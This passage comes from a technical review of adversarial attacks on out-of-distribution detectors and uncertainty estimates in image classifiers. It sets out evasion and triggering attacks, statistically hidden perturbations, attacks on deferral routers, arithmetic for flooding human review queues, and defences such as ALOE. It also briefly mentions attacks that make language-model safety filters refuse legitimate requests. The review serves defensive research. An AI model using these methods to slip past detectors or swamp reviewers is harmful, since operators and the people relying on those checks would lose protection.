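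They tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network, with a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Without an attack, it caught more than 78% of the novel images from each dataset. After 100 steps of PGD, it missed 68.8% of the pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at a budget of 8/255 and 97.4% at 16/255. For photographs collected from the internet, it missed 81.6% at 8/255 and 98.7% at 16/255. In the paper's summary for CIFAR-10 networks, the attack raised average confidence on novel images from 0.53 to 1.00, slightly above the 0.99 for real CIFAR-10 images.

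Random noise was an exception, with ODIN missing only 4.2% of attacked noise images at 16/255. But when Sehwag and colleagues switched to another network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN missed nearly 100%, so the resistance came from the first network, not from ODIN.

Sehwag and colleagues' second detector used a network trained to spread its output evenly over the classes for synthetic images at the edge of the training data. It missed 46.4% of attacked ImageNet pictures at 8/255 and 47.5% at 16/255, which looks much better than ODIN. However, the share it missed stayed well below 100% even when they removed the perturbation budget. An attacker without a budget could replace the picture with a CIFAR-10 image, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so the attack was failing to find solutions that existed. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave the attack little useful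 information, and the true vulnerability is probably higher than 47.5%.

Adversarial training on familiar images did not solve the problem either. Sehwag and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this time without a detector. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack produced the target class for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 44.9% of ImageNet images and 87.9% of noise images. The successful noise images had an average confidence of 0.86. Adversarial training had made the network resist changes to images like its training data, but an attacker can start from any image.

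### A budget of one brightness level

Chen and colleagues used a budget one-sixteenth the size of Sehwag and colleagues' largest. In their best-known result, they attacked a CIFAR-10 detector trained with outlier exposure, which had learned to assign low confidence to a large set of unrelated images from the web. The attack raised the detector's average FPR95 across six novel datasets from 4.47% to 99.99%.

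This figure seems to combine evasion with triggering. Chen and colleagues define a detector's error under attack to include both altered familiar inputs and altered novel ones, and their plots show the scores of the two kinds moving in opposite directions. The threshold used for FPR95 also depends on the familiar inputs in the test. If an attack lowers their scores, the threshold has to drop too, and the detector accepts more novel inputs.

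In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, evasion alone raised the acceptance of novel inputs to 56%. If the attacker also lowers the familiar scores by the same 1.5 points, the threshold that accepts 95% of the attacked familiar inputs falls to −0.145, and 95% of the attacked novel inputs pass. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained to resist attacks had a lower AUROC when the attack altered both familiar and novel images than when it altered only one kind.

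A developer normally sets the threshold once, on unaltered images, so the 95.52-point rise overstates the effect of evasion alone. It better describes what happens when an attacker controls every image the detector receives.

The same experiment on German traffic signs gave a less uniform result. Attacks on both kinds of image at 1/255 raised MSP's FPR95 from 1.1% to 97.6%, but outlier exposure's only from 0.02% to 25.9%. At 2/255, one brightness level more, outlier exposure reached 96.8%, about the same as MSP at 1/255. ALOE, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, was more robust.

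### Large models, and inputs near and far

The networks in these tests were small, and better detectors might have been harder to fool. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested this with a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The model was trained first on a very large image collection and then on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The "near" novel images came from CIFAR-10, which looks similar to CIFAR-100 but has different classes, and the "far" ones were house numbers.

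Fort altered only the novel images, so these results measure evasion alone. The attack altered 128 images in 30 steps, each along the sign of the score's gradient. The table gives the AUROC before the attack and after a change of 1/255.

| Score | Novel images | No attack | Attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 (near) | 94.68% | below 10% |
| MSP | CIFAR-10 (near) | 94.28% | 27.48% |
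| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 (near) | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 (near) | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| Mahalanobis | House numbers (far) | 99.40% | 34.47% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | House numbers (far) | 97.19% | 43.22% |

CLIP is a separate model that rates how well a picture matches text. Its score here is the best match with the name of a familiar class minus the best match with the name of a novel one. The relative Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class average minus the distance to the average of the whole training set. Its detection performance fell far less than the ordinary version's on novel images similar to the training data, but most of that advantage disappeared on images of house numbers.

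House numbers were easier to detect than CIFAR-10 images before an attack and harder after one. Fort calls this weak evidence that far inputs are more vulnerable, a fair description because the comparison covers only one pair of datasets. The result does show that how well a detector separates unmodified images is a poor guide to how far an attack can move its score.

The results also depend on whether the attacker alters the image before or after the system enlarges it. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so the system first enlarges each 32 × 32 picture. Fort's main attack altered the enlarged version, which has 442,368 pixel values instead of 3,072. When Fort altered the small picture before enlargement, in a test on 32 images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell only to 93.11%. Someone who uploads a small picture can alter it only before enlargement, because changing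 the enlarged version requires access to the system's internal processing.

However, the 93.11% may overstate the detector's robustness. Fort chose the step size arbitrarily and estimated the score at 1/255 by interpolating between steps, whereas PGD would have kept searching for a stronger attack within the budget.

Averaging the scores of two networks helped somewhat, even though the attack targeted the average. With the Mahalanobis score, the attacked networks had AUROCs of 56.14% and 54.94% individually and 68.67% together. With the relative Mahalanobis score, the pair had an AUROC of 78.64%. Fort recommends both measures as easy improvements but expects safety-critical uses to need stronger ones.

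### Undefended detectors in 2026

Stoica and colleagues tested older and newer detectors in the same way, on networks that take 32 × 32 images directly. Their score-maximising attack ran for 40 steps and altered only novel images, which came from six datasets. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.81% | 25.06% | 3.76% |
| Energy | 55.20% | 22.85% | 3.24% |
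| ODIN | 52.57% | 25.85% | 5.62% |
| fDBD | 69.51% | 43.52% | 17.86% |
| PRO with fDBD | 74.88% | 47.59% | 19.62% |

At 2/255, the first three scores are little better than guessing. At 8/255, the MSP detector accepts 99.99% of the attacked images with the usual threshold. On CIFAR-100, MSP is already below 50% at 2/255.

These figures also suggest how much it matters to attack both kinds of image. Chen and colleagues' two-sided attack left MSP with an AUROC of 1.16% at 2/255, compared with 57.81% here. The gap is very wide, although the comparison is rough because the networks and some of the datasets differ.

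The newer detectors did better but were still far from secure. The fDBD score estimates how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes, assuming that novel inputs lie closer to them. PRO makes small changes to the input to lower its score, then uses the lowered score for detection, because the scores of novel images tend to fall further. Stoica and colleagues argue that this should help against score-minimising attacks but leave PRO vulnerable to score-maximising ones. Their CIFAR-10 results don't support this, since PRO improved on plain fDBD at every budget, though it did slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

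Rejecting suspiciously high scores would catch attacked images that overshoot, as they do when the AUROC is near zero. But an attacker who knew about the rule could stop as soon as the score reached a typical value for familiar images.

### Attacks on the classifier instead of the detector

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 detectors could flag as abnormal familiar images that had been altered to make the classifier return the wrong class, and found all 16 inadequate. The alterations were not designed to influence the detectors' scores, so the experiment did not test evasion.

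With PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, MSP accepted 99.3% of the altered images and the Mahalanobis detector accepted 47.8%. Whether these count as errors depends on whether an altered picture of a cat is still familiar, which is the dispute described earlier. Lorenz and colleagues describe such images as altered versions of familiar data. They adopt Chen and colleagues' rule that a small change doesn't alter which group an image belongs to, and under that rule accepting the images is correct.

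The two tests can also rank detectors very differently. The Mahalanobis detector and its relative version were among the best in Lorenz and colleagues' study, where the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 84.5% in the PGD test on CIFAR-10. In Fort's experiment, its AUROC fell to 41.33% at an eighth of the budget because the attack targeted the Mahalanobis score itself. A developer who chose a detector from Lorenz and colleagues' results would know only how it performs against attacks that don't target it.

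### Imitating familiar inputs at every layer

The attacks described so far maximize one score, so a detector that measures something else may still flag the resulting images. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, developed a more general method, the statistical indistinguishability attack. It alters a whole group of images so that their features have the same distribution as those of natural images.

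To compare two groups at layer $i$, the attack uses the maximum mean discrepancy, $\text{MMD}_i$. This starts from a similarity between two images that is 1 if their features are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. It then compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between them. If the groups have the same distribution, the two agree and the discrepancy is close to zero. For starting images $X_0$, natural guide images $X_g$ and changes $\Delta$, the attack solves

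$$\min_{\Delta} \; \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{MMD}_i(X_g,\, X_0 + \Delta) + \sum_{j} L(x_j + \Delta_j,\, T_j)$$

The second sum is small if the classifier assigns each altered image $x_j + \Delta_j$ to its target class $T_j$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden compared with reaching the target.

The sum over all $N$ layers was necessary. Kaya and colleagues first altered CIFAR-10 images to change their class while imitating natural images at the fifth layer only. A statistical test on 100 images detected the attack 3% of the time at that layer, but 100% of the time at the fourteenth. When they imitated natural images at all layers together, the detection rate was at most 3% at every layer, and 97% of the altered images still reached their target class.

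They then tried the method on novel inputs, attacking ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large features before computing the energy score. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as the novel images, ReAct's FPR95 was 19%. An attack with a budget of 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, raised this to 95%. The threshold also accepts 95% of real CIFAR-10 images, so the altered house numbers passed as often as familiar images. In Stoica and colleagues' tests, by contrast, more than 99% of attacked images passed at a budget of 8/255, a sign that their scores had risen above those of familiar images. An upper limit on the score would be much less useful against the altered house numbers than against those images.

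Checking inputs in groups is not a reliable defence either. Kaya and colleagues tested a detector that compares samples of aircraft photographs. Before the attack, it always detected when 100 pictures of Boeing 737s were replaced by 100 of Boeing 747s. After the attack, it never detected the change, even with 300 pictures. Very large samples do help. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a specialised test that used 2,000 altered images detected the attack 78% of the time, but an attacker who needs only one image accepted would never supply that many.

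### How far white-box results carry

A successful attack is solid evidence of a weakness, since anyone can run the altered image through the network and see that the detector accepts it. But an attack can miss changes that would have worked, as Sehwag and colleagues' unlimited attack did, so the best possible evasion attack in the same setting would leave the detectors with AUROCs no higher than those above.

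The budget in evasion tests, which limits how much an attack may change an image, is artificial. Sehwag and colleagues use one because it preserves whatever content the attacker wants to keep and lets a test measure how close accepted images lie to arbitrary novel ones. A real attacker can still make larger or different changes. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched for the worst cases among several kinds of variation and found notable drops in performance in all ten of the strong detectors it tested. Three of them had been trained against small pixel changes but were vulnerable to affine changes, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling an image.

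In other respects the tests favour the attacker, who knows the weights and can set the network's exact input values. A person who sticks something on a mailbox controls neither the camera nor the enlargement step that mattered so much in Fort's experiment. Sehwag and colleagues also tested a commercial service and printed signs, where the attacker has less control.

The acceptance rates cover only attacked images, so they don't measure how often attacks will happen. Acceptance also doesn't always cause harm. Lowering the entropy tends to strengthen whichever class already leads, and the resulting mistake may not matter. For example, a car that mistakes a mailbox for a speed-limit sign won't change its behavior if it is already obeying that limit. Sehwag and colleagues chose the target class, so the result of their attack didn't depend on which class was already leading.

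Most of the evidence also comes from small images. Lorenz and colleagues note that developers of recent detectors mainly use ImageNet, while tests of detectors built to resist attacks mostly use CIFAR-10. Reported accuracy and measured robustness therefore often come from different datasets.

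## Experiments that make detectors reject familiar inputs

Most attack experiments on OOD detectors start from novel images. Triggering attacks use the same tools to alter familiar images so that the detector rejects them. Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to consider familiar inputs altered in this way. This can be true only of OOD detectors, because Barreno and colleagues had described the equivalent attack on spam filters and intrusion detection systems more than a decade earlier.

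### The triggering objective

For detectors based on the softmax, Chen and colleagues push the network's output towards the uniform distribution, in which each of the $K$ classes has a share of $1/K$. The attack uses PGD to lower the cross-entropy between the two:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = p_i - \frac{1}{K}$$

The derivative is positive for every class with more than an equal share, so the attack lowers the logits of those classes and raises the others.

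The stop sign with logits of 10, 7 and 6 had a confidence of 0.936, so a detector with a threshold of 0.90 accepts it. The derivatives of the attack's loss with respect to the three logits are 0.60, −0.29 and −0.32. If the attack moves the logits to 9, 7.5 and 6.5, the confidence falls to 0.77 and the detector rejects the sign, even though "stop" still has the highest logit and the classifier would have read the sign correctly. The attack only has to bring the confidence below the threshold, so the output can stay far from uniform.

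An attacker could also reverse the evasion objective and raise the entropy, but the entropy's gradient is very small for very confident predictions. With class probabilities of 0.9999, 0.00005 and 0.00005, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the top logit is about −0.001, while the derivative of $L$ is 0.67. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the difference matters only when the gradient is small enough to be rounded to zero, which can happen with networks that are almost certain. For the Mahalanobis detector, the attack increases $-\log q(x)$, which moves the image's features away from the class averages.

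In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues altered familiar and novel images together, so the results don't show how well triggering works alone. They do show the most a developer could gain by moving the threshold, because the reported detection error is measured at the best possible threshold. This error is the average of the share of familiar images rejected and the share of novel images accepted, which are the success rates of the two attacks. For the MSP and outlier exposure detectors on CIFAR-10, it reached 50% at a budget of 1/255, so the two rates added up to about 100% or more at every threshold. For MSP on traffic signs, the error was 26%, so the two rates still added up to 52% at the best threshold.

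### Triggering compared with evasion

Stoica and colleagues ran the two attacks separately. Their score-minimising attack, which altered only familiar images, lowered the AUROC of MSP on CIFAR-10 to 68.44% at a budget of 2/255, 48.73% at 4/255 and 27.89% at 8/255. Triggering was harder than evasion, which lowered AUROC further at every budget for MSP and every other undefended score they tested on CIFAR-10.

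On CIFAR-100 the difference is much less consistent. These are the AUROCs at 8/255:

| Score | CIFAR-10, triggering | CIFAR-10, evasion | CIFAR-100, triggering | CIFAR-100, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 27.89% | 3.76% | 18.46% | 5.73% |
| Energy | 20.79% | 3.24% | 2.11% | 5.23% |
| GEN | 26.04% | 3.51% | 3.69% | 5.87% |
| ODIN | 24.81% | 5.62% | 4.75% | 10.90% |
| fDBD | 35.54% | 17.86% | 11.03% | 11.02% |
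| PRO with fDBD | 54.11% | 19.62% | 15.18% | 9.31% |

GEN is a score based on a generalised form of entropy. On CIFAR-100, triggering did more damage than evasion to energy, GEN and ODIN, and equal damage to fDBD. For energy and ODIN, triggering was already more damaging at a perturbation size of 4/255. Developers therefore can't assume that attacks on familiar inputs do less damage.

Another measurement by Stoica and colleagues may explain why the two datasets differ. They added random noise to each image 25 times and recorded how much the GEN score varied. On CIFAR-10, the scores of novel images varied more, and this variation alone separated novel from familiar images with an AUROC of 70.45%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 34.35%, which means that the scores of familiar images tended to vary more. A score that changes easily under random noise is probably also easy for an attacker to change,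 although random noise is a much weaker test than a pattern designed to fool the detector.

When a detector changes an input before scoring it, the direction of the change also matters. At 8/255, ODIN, which changes inputs to raise their scores, did better than MSP against evasion and worse against triggering on both datasets. PRO, which changes inputs to lower their scores, raised fDBD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 18.6 points against triggering but by only 1.8 against evasion. This fits Stoica and colleagues' view that such methods mainly defend against one of the two attacks. However, their attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score, so an attack that accounted for PRO's changes might do better.

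An operator would most want to know the share of familiar inputs that fall below a threshold set before the attack, but none of these figures measures it. The FPR95 doesn't either, because its threshold moves with the attacked images. With a fixed threshold, the detector would accept no more novel images than before, and the attack's only effect would be to send more familiar inputs to the fallback.

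### Attacks that leave the label alone

Operators who monitor a classifier's accuracy may notice an attack that makes it err. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack that such monitoring would miss. It keeps every predicted label and changes only the confidence, lowering it for correct predictions and raising it for wrong ones:

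1. Find the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the confidence in the predicted label.
2. If the label is correct, move every value by $\epsilon$ in the opposite direction. If it is wrong, move every value by $\epsilon$ in that direction.
3. If the label has changed, halve $\epsilon$ and try again, up to a set number of times.

For correct predictions, this is a triggering attack on any system that rejects low-confidence inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv studied such systems, which use confidence to catch mistakes as well as novel inputs. They measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible acceptance rates.

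For EfficientNetB0, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, this average was 6.9% without an attack. A white-box attack with a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness levels, raised it to 55.3%, while accuracy stayed at 77.67%. If every wrong prediction had ranked above every correct one, the average would have been 55.8%, so the attack reversed the ranking almost completely. If a user had kept only the 20% most confident predictions, almost all of them would have been wrong.

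A budget of 0.0005, an eighth of a brightness level, still raised the average to 29.2%. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so for this version the attacker must control the exact numbers that enter the network. In a black-box version, the attacker crafted the changes on ten other networks and obtained only labels from the target. With a budget of 0.05, this raised EfficientNetB0's average error to 30.1%.

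Two more elaborate ways of estimating confidence gave limited protection. Averaging ten ResNet50 networks reduced the average error from 26.9% for a single network to 13.4% at a budget of 0.0005, but only from 55.5% to 51.1% at 0.005. SelectiveNet has a separate output that learns which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, an attack on that output raised the error among accepted images from 0.67% to 7.72%. An attack on the softmax confidence raised it to 8.29%, even though SelectiveNet doesn't use that confidence to reject inputs.

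The full attack requires the attacker to know which predictions are correct, or to have another model that can guess well. Galil and El-Yaniv mention a cruder version in which someone who wants to bankrupt a lender raises the confidence of every approval and lowers that of every refusal. An attacker who only wants to cause rejections needs no labels, because lowering the confidence of every prediction is enough. That would leave accuracy unchanged but increase the number of rejected inputs, which an operator can monitor.

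Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, put both directions into one formula. For an uncertainty estimate $U$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < \epsilon} \; \gamma \, U(x+\delta)$$

with $\gamma = 1$ for an overconfidence attack and $\gamma = -1$ for an underconfidence attack. They classify the second as a threat to availability and give the example of a doctor who has to spend extra time on tumour diagnoses that a model has marked as uncertain. Their experiments cover only overconfidence, so the paper defines the triggering attack without testing it.

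### Whether adversarial training limits the damage

A year later, a partly different group tested the underconfidence attack in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024). They asked whether networks trained to keep the right label under attack also keep a stable level of uncertainty, and they used the same uniform target as Chen and colleagues.

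Their theoretical argument covers two classes. Suppose the true probability of class A is $z$, and an attacker can lower the predicted probability of the correct class by $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is the prediction for the unaltered input, adversarial training minimises

$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

and the minimum lies at $\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$. For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network predicts 0.74 instead of 0.9. Adversarial training therefore makes networks less confident, which leaves an overconfidence attack with further to go. Against underconfidence attacks, the argument is that uncertainty between two classes is highest exactly where the label flips, so a network that resists flips also resists being pushed to maximum uncertainty.

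That second argument offers little reassurance to someone operating a detector, because the threshold is usually set well short of maximum uncertainty. The altered stop sign above fell below the threshold even though its label did not change.

The experiment used 23 adversarially trained networks, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, with 8,000 images from each dataset. For every image, Ledda and colleagues ran 150 steps of PGD to raise the entropy and 150 to lower it, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest values they reached. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average gap ranged from 0.335 to 0.920 across the networks, excluding one whose gradients are known to mislead attacks. That is 15% to 40% of the maximum possible entropy for ten classes, which is 2.30. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the average gap was 20% to 33% of the maximum.

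Individual images differed widely from these averages. In several CIFAR-10 networks, the underconfidence attack left the entropy of some images near 0.1 and raised that of the others to about 1.6. For a review queue, the number of high-entropy images matters more than the average entropy.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that developers can rely on existing adversarially trained networks instead of building a special defence. Their evidence is incomplete because the test included no ordinary networks for comparison. In a separate test, they altered only novel images, so that test measured evasion.

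Galil and El-Yaniv had reached the opposite conclusion, but they tested only one network trained partly on attacked images, an EfficientNetB0. They saw no significant gain, though their figures are more mixed. At a white-box budget of 0.0005, the average error was 14.5% for this network and 29.2% for the ordinary one. At 0.005, it was 57.0% and 55.3%, so the benefit disappeared. The network was also a weak test of adversarial training because it was trained with AdvProp, which uses attacked images mainly to improve accuracy on normal ones. The two papers are compatible if adversarial training reduces how far an attacker can move the confidence, but often not enough to stop them from crossing a threshold or scrambling a ranking.

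### Attacks on systems that defer to experts

In learning to defer, a router learns to send each input either to the main model or to one of several fallback experts, which may be people or other models, depending on which is likely to do best. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked only the router. The model and the experts still answered the original input, so any loss of accuracy came from the router's choices.

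An untargeted attack sends the input to anyone except the best choice, while a targeted attack sends it to one particular expert. Montreuil and colleagues say a targeted attacker might want to overload that expert, or to earn money if the expert is an accomplice paid per case.

They tested both on CIFAR-100 with a main model that was right 61.0% of the time and three simulated experts. The third expert knew only five of the 100 classes. They propose a defence called SARD.

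| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | No attack | Untargeted | Towards expert 1 | Towards expert 2 | Towards expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router | 72.8% | 17.2% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
| Router with SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 64.8% |
| Targeted expert alone | – | – | 53.9% | 45.1% | 5.8% |

Montreuil and colleagues don't report how many images each expert received, but we can estimate this from the accuracies in their table. When the attack targeted expert 1 or 2, the system's accuracy was almost exactly that expert's own, as it would be if nearly every image went to that expert. For expert 3, the accuracy is consistent with about 89% of images going to that expert, assuming the system kept its normal accuracy of 72.8% on the rest. If the targeted expert were a person, the attack would send that person most of the system's work.

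SARD trains the router with an added penalty for the largest shift that a change within the budget can cause in the differences between the router's scores for the available agents. This lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images by 5.8 points. Performance without an attack fell less in the other two tests. In object detection, the standard precision score fell from 44.4 to 43.9 without an attack but rose from 9.7 to 39.0 under the untargeted attack. In predicting Californian house prices, attacks raised the ordinary router's error from 0.17 to as much as 0.41, but the defended router's error never exceeded 0.18.

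The defended router looks less effective when compared with a system that never defers. Under the untargeted attack on CIFAR-100, the router with SARD reached 49.8%, well below the main model's 61.0%. In object detection, it scored between 39.0 and 39.7 under attack, while the main model alone scored 39.5. It remained clearly better than the main model under attack only for house prices, where the main model's error was 0.27. Montreuil and colleagues also prove that a router close to the best value of their training objective is close to the best possible worst-case allocation. This supports their choice of objective but doesn't provide a certificate for any particular input.

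Attackers can also make language models' safety filters refuse legitimate requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) showed this in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, and they treat it as a form of denial of service.

### How few triggered inputs fill a review queue

None of these experiments measured the effect on the people who review rejected inputs, but a hypothetical case shows the scale. Suppose a system receives 10,000 familiar inputs a day, its detector routinely rejects 500 of them, and the reviewers can handle 600 cases. An attacker who alters inputs that the detector would otherwise have accepted needs 100 successes, or 1% of the day's traffic, to use up the reviewers' spare capacity. If the attack works half the time, the attacker has to alter 200 inputs.

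Any further triggered inputs create a backlog. With $a$ triggered inputs a day, where $a$ is at least 100, the backlog after $t$ days is

$$B(t) = (500 + a - 600)\,t = (a - 100)\,t$$

If the reviewers work through cases in order, a new case waits $B/600$ days. Once the attack stops, they have only the spare 100 reviews a day to catch up. After a ten-day attack, the situation would be as follows:

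| Triggered inputs per day | Backlog | Wait for a new case | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | none | none |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1.7 days | 10 days |
| 300 | 2,000 | 3.3 days | 20 days |
| 600 | 5,000 | 8.3 days | 50 days |

The wait affects every case in the queue, including novel inputs that need human review. Spare capacity protects the system, rather than its size. If it had enough reviewers for 1,000 cases a day, the attacker would need 500 successes a day instead of 100.

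The operator would probably notice an extra 100 rejections in a day. If routine rejections are independent, their daily number has a standard deviation of about 22, though real traffic fluctuates more than this. But the total doesn't show which of the 600 cases the attacker caused.

The operator could lower the threshold as an emergency measure, but the detector would then accept more novel inputs. To make room for 400 triggered inputs a day, the operator would have to cut routine rejections from 500 to 200. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, that means lowering the threshold from 1.355 to about 0.95, which raises the share of novel inputs accepted from 9% to 17%. This works only if the triggered inputs don't start to pass too. A triggering attack can therefore roughly double the number of novel inputs that get through, even without an evasion attack.

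If the fallback is a safe stop instead of human review, a single triggered input can be enough to do harm, because the attacker doesn't need to fill a review queue.

### Whether a detector should reject manipulated inputs anyway

Rejecting a familiar input that someone has tampered with is arguably not a failure. A cautious system should perhaps refuse to act on such an input, whatever it shows, because an attacker who can lower the confidence of a prediction can often change the prediction too. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an attack on the classifier at 1/255 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.08% to 25.38%. A person would almost certainly still recognise what the attacked pictures show, so sending them to human review would prevent many errors.

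Chen and colleagues' reply rests on their definition, under which a familiar input stays familiar after a small change. A car that rejects a slightly altered stop sign still fails to do what the sign requires. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack supports this practical point. It changed none of the predicted labels, so rejecting the correct predictions whose confidence it lowered would have prevented no errors.

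Chen and colleagues' supporting experiment is less convincing. Their detectors rejected few images altered to fool the classifier, but the same paper shows that these detectors are easily misled. On CIFAR-100, the MSP detector rejected 0.06% of the altered images, compared with 5% of unaltered ones. Altered images can't be more familiar than real ones, so the attack probably raised the MSP score by making the classifier very confident in a wrong class.

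It is better to base the decision on what a rejection achieves and who bears the consequences. If a loan applicant alters their own documents, human review is a reasonable response, and the delay falls mainly on the applicant. If an outsider alters other people's hospital scans, the delay falls on the patients. The backlog also grows at the same rate whether or not each rejection is justified, so 200 triggered inputs a day still produce a backlog of 1,000 cases in ten days.

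A detector that could distinguish tampered inputs from novel ones would ease the conflict. The system could respond to tampering by taking a new photograph or requesting the original file instead of using up a review. However, Tramèr's theorem limits how much such a detector can help.

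## Detectors trained to resist attack

Adversarial training trains a network to keep its score stable when thousands of pixels each change a little, which ordinary training does not do. At every step, the developer runs a short PGD attack on the current batch of images, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the desired output for the altered images too. The attacks change as the weights do, so the network always trains on pixel changes that work against its current version.

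A developer training a robust detector has to choose which images to alter and what output the detector should give for them. Early methods altered only novel images, which trains a network to resist evasion but not triggering. Later methods also altered familiar images.

### Training against evasion only

Many of these methods build on outlier exposure, which adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

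$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(x')\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is a familiar image with label $y$, and $x'$ is an outlier, an image from an unrelated collection. $L$ is the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution, the same quantity that a triggering attack lowers. Lowering it on outliers makes the network's predictions for them less confident, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts relative to classification.

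Hein and colleagues' experiment with noise images, described earlier, used a method called ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training). It replaces each outlier with the worst version of it that the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in B(x',\epsilon)} L(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

The mailbox picture, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, has an $L$ of 1.41. The evasion attack raised $L$ to 3.02 by moving the logits to 5, 1 and 0. ACET trains the network on the altered picture to bring $L$ back down towards its minimum, which is 1.10 for three classes. It leaves the familiar images unaltered, so it never trains the network on triggering attacks.

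Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, gave the network an extra class for "none of these" and used the probability of that class to reject inputs. They attacked half of the outliers in each training batch and left the rest clean. They also chose the outliers more carefully, because a network soon learns to reject most random web images and gains little from more of them. Before each round of training on CIFAR-10, they drew 400,000 outliers and sorted them by how familiar they looked to the current network. They skipped the 50,000 most familiar and trained on the next 100,000. Skipping the most familiar images makes sense because a large web collection can contain real cats and trucks, which the network shouldn't learn to reject.

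Chen and colleagues then ran a 40-step evasion attack at 8/255. The detector with plain outlier exposure accepted 99.9% of the attacked images. ACET, trained for this comparison on the same web images as ATOM instead of on noise, accepted 74.5%, and ATOM accepted 20.6%. A stronger attack, with 100 steps and five random starts, raised ATOM's acceptance rate to 26.9%. Choosing the outliers instead of drawing them at random accounted for 23.8 points of ATOM's advantage.

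ATOM's average hides large differences between the six novel datasets. Two of them contain the same collection of scene photographs, which Chen and colleagues cropped to 32 × 32 pixels for one dataset and shrank to that size for the other. ATOM accepted 0.4% of the attacked crops and 52.8% of the attacked shrunken pictures.

ATOM has almost no resistance to triggering. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked only the familiar images at 8/255, and ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.3% to 15.6%. If a car used ATOM, an attacker would find it harder to pass off a mailbox as a stop sign but could still get real stop signs rejected.

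### Training against both attacks

ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure) alters both kinds of image. Chen and colleagues proposed it in the paper that introduced the two attacks, and it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in B(x,\epsilon)} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in B(x',\epsilon)} L(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

The second term is the same as in ACET. The first is standard adversarial training for classifiers. Its attack lowers the probability of the correct label, but doesn't always trigger the detector. An altered stop sign may end up as a confident "yield", which a confidence-based detector would accept. A triggering attack also has to lower the probability of "stop", so training against either attack gives some protection against the other.

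Chen and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of ALOE. One trains on attacked familiar images without outliers, and the other, adversarial outlier exposure (AOE), adds clean outliers. When both familiar and unfamiliar test images were attacked at 1/255 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 25.1% for plain outlier exposure, 66.7% for training on attacked familiar images alone, 78.4% for AOE and 91.3% for ALOE. ALOE's FPR95 was still 54.0%, which is high for such a small perturbation.

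ALOE worked much better on German traffic signs. Its FPR95 was 0.7% at 1/255 and 4.0% at 2/255, far lower than with plain outlier exposure. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on traffic signs and 3.6 on CIFAR-100.

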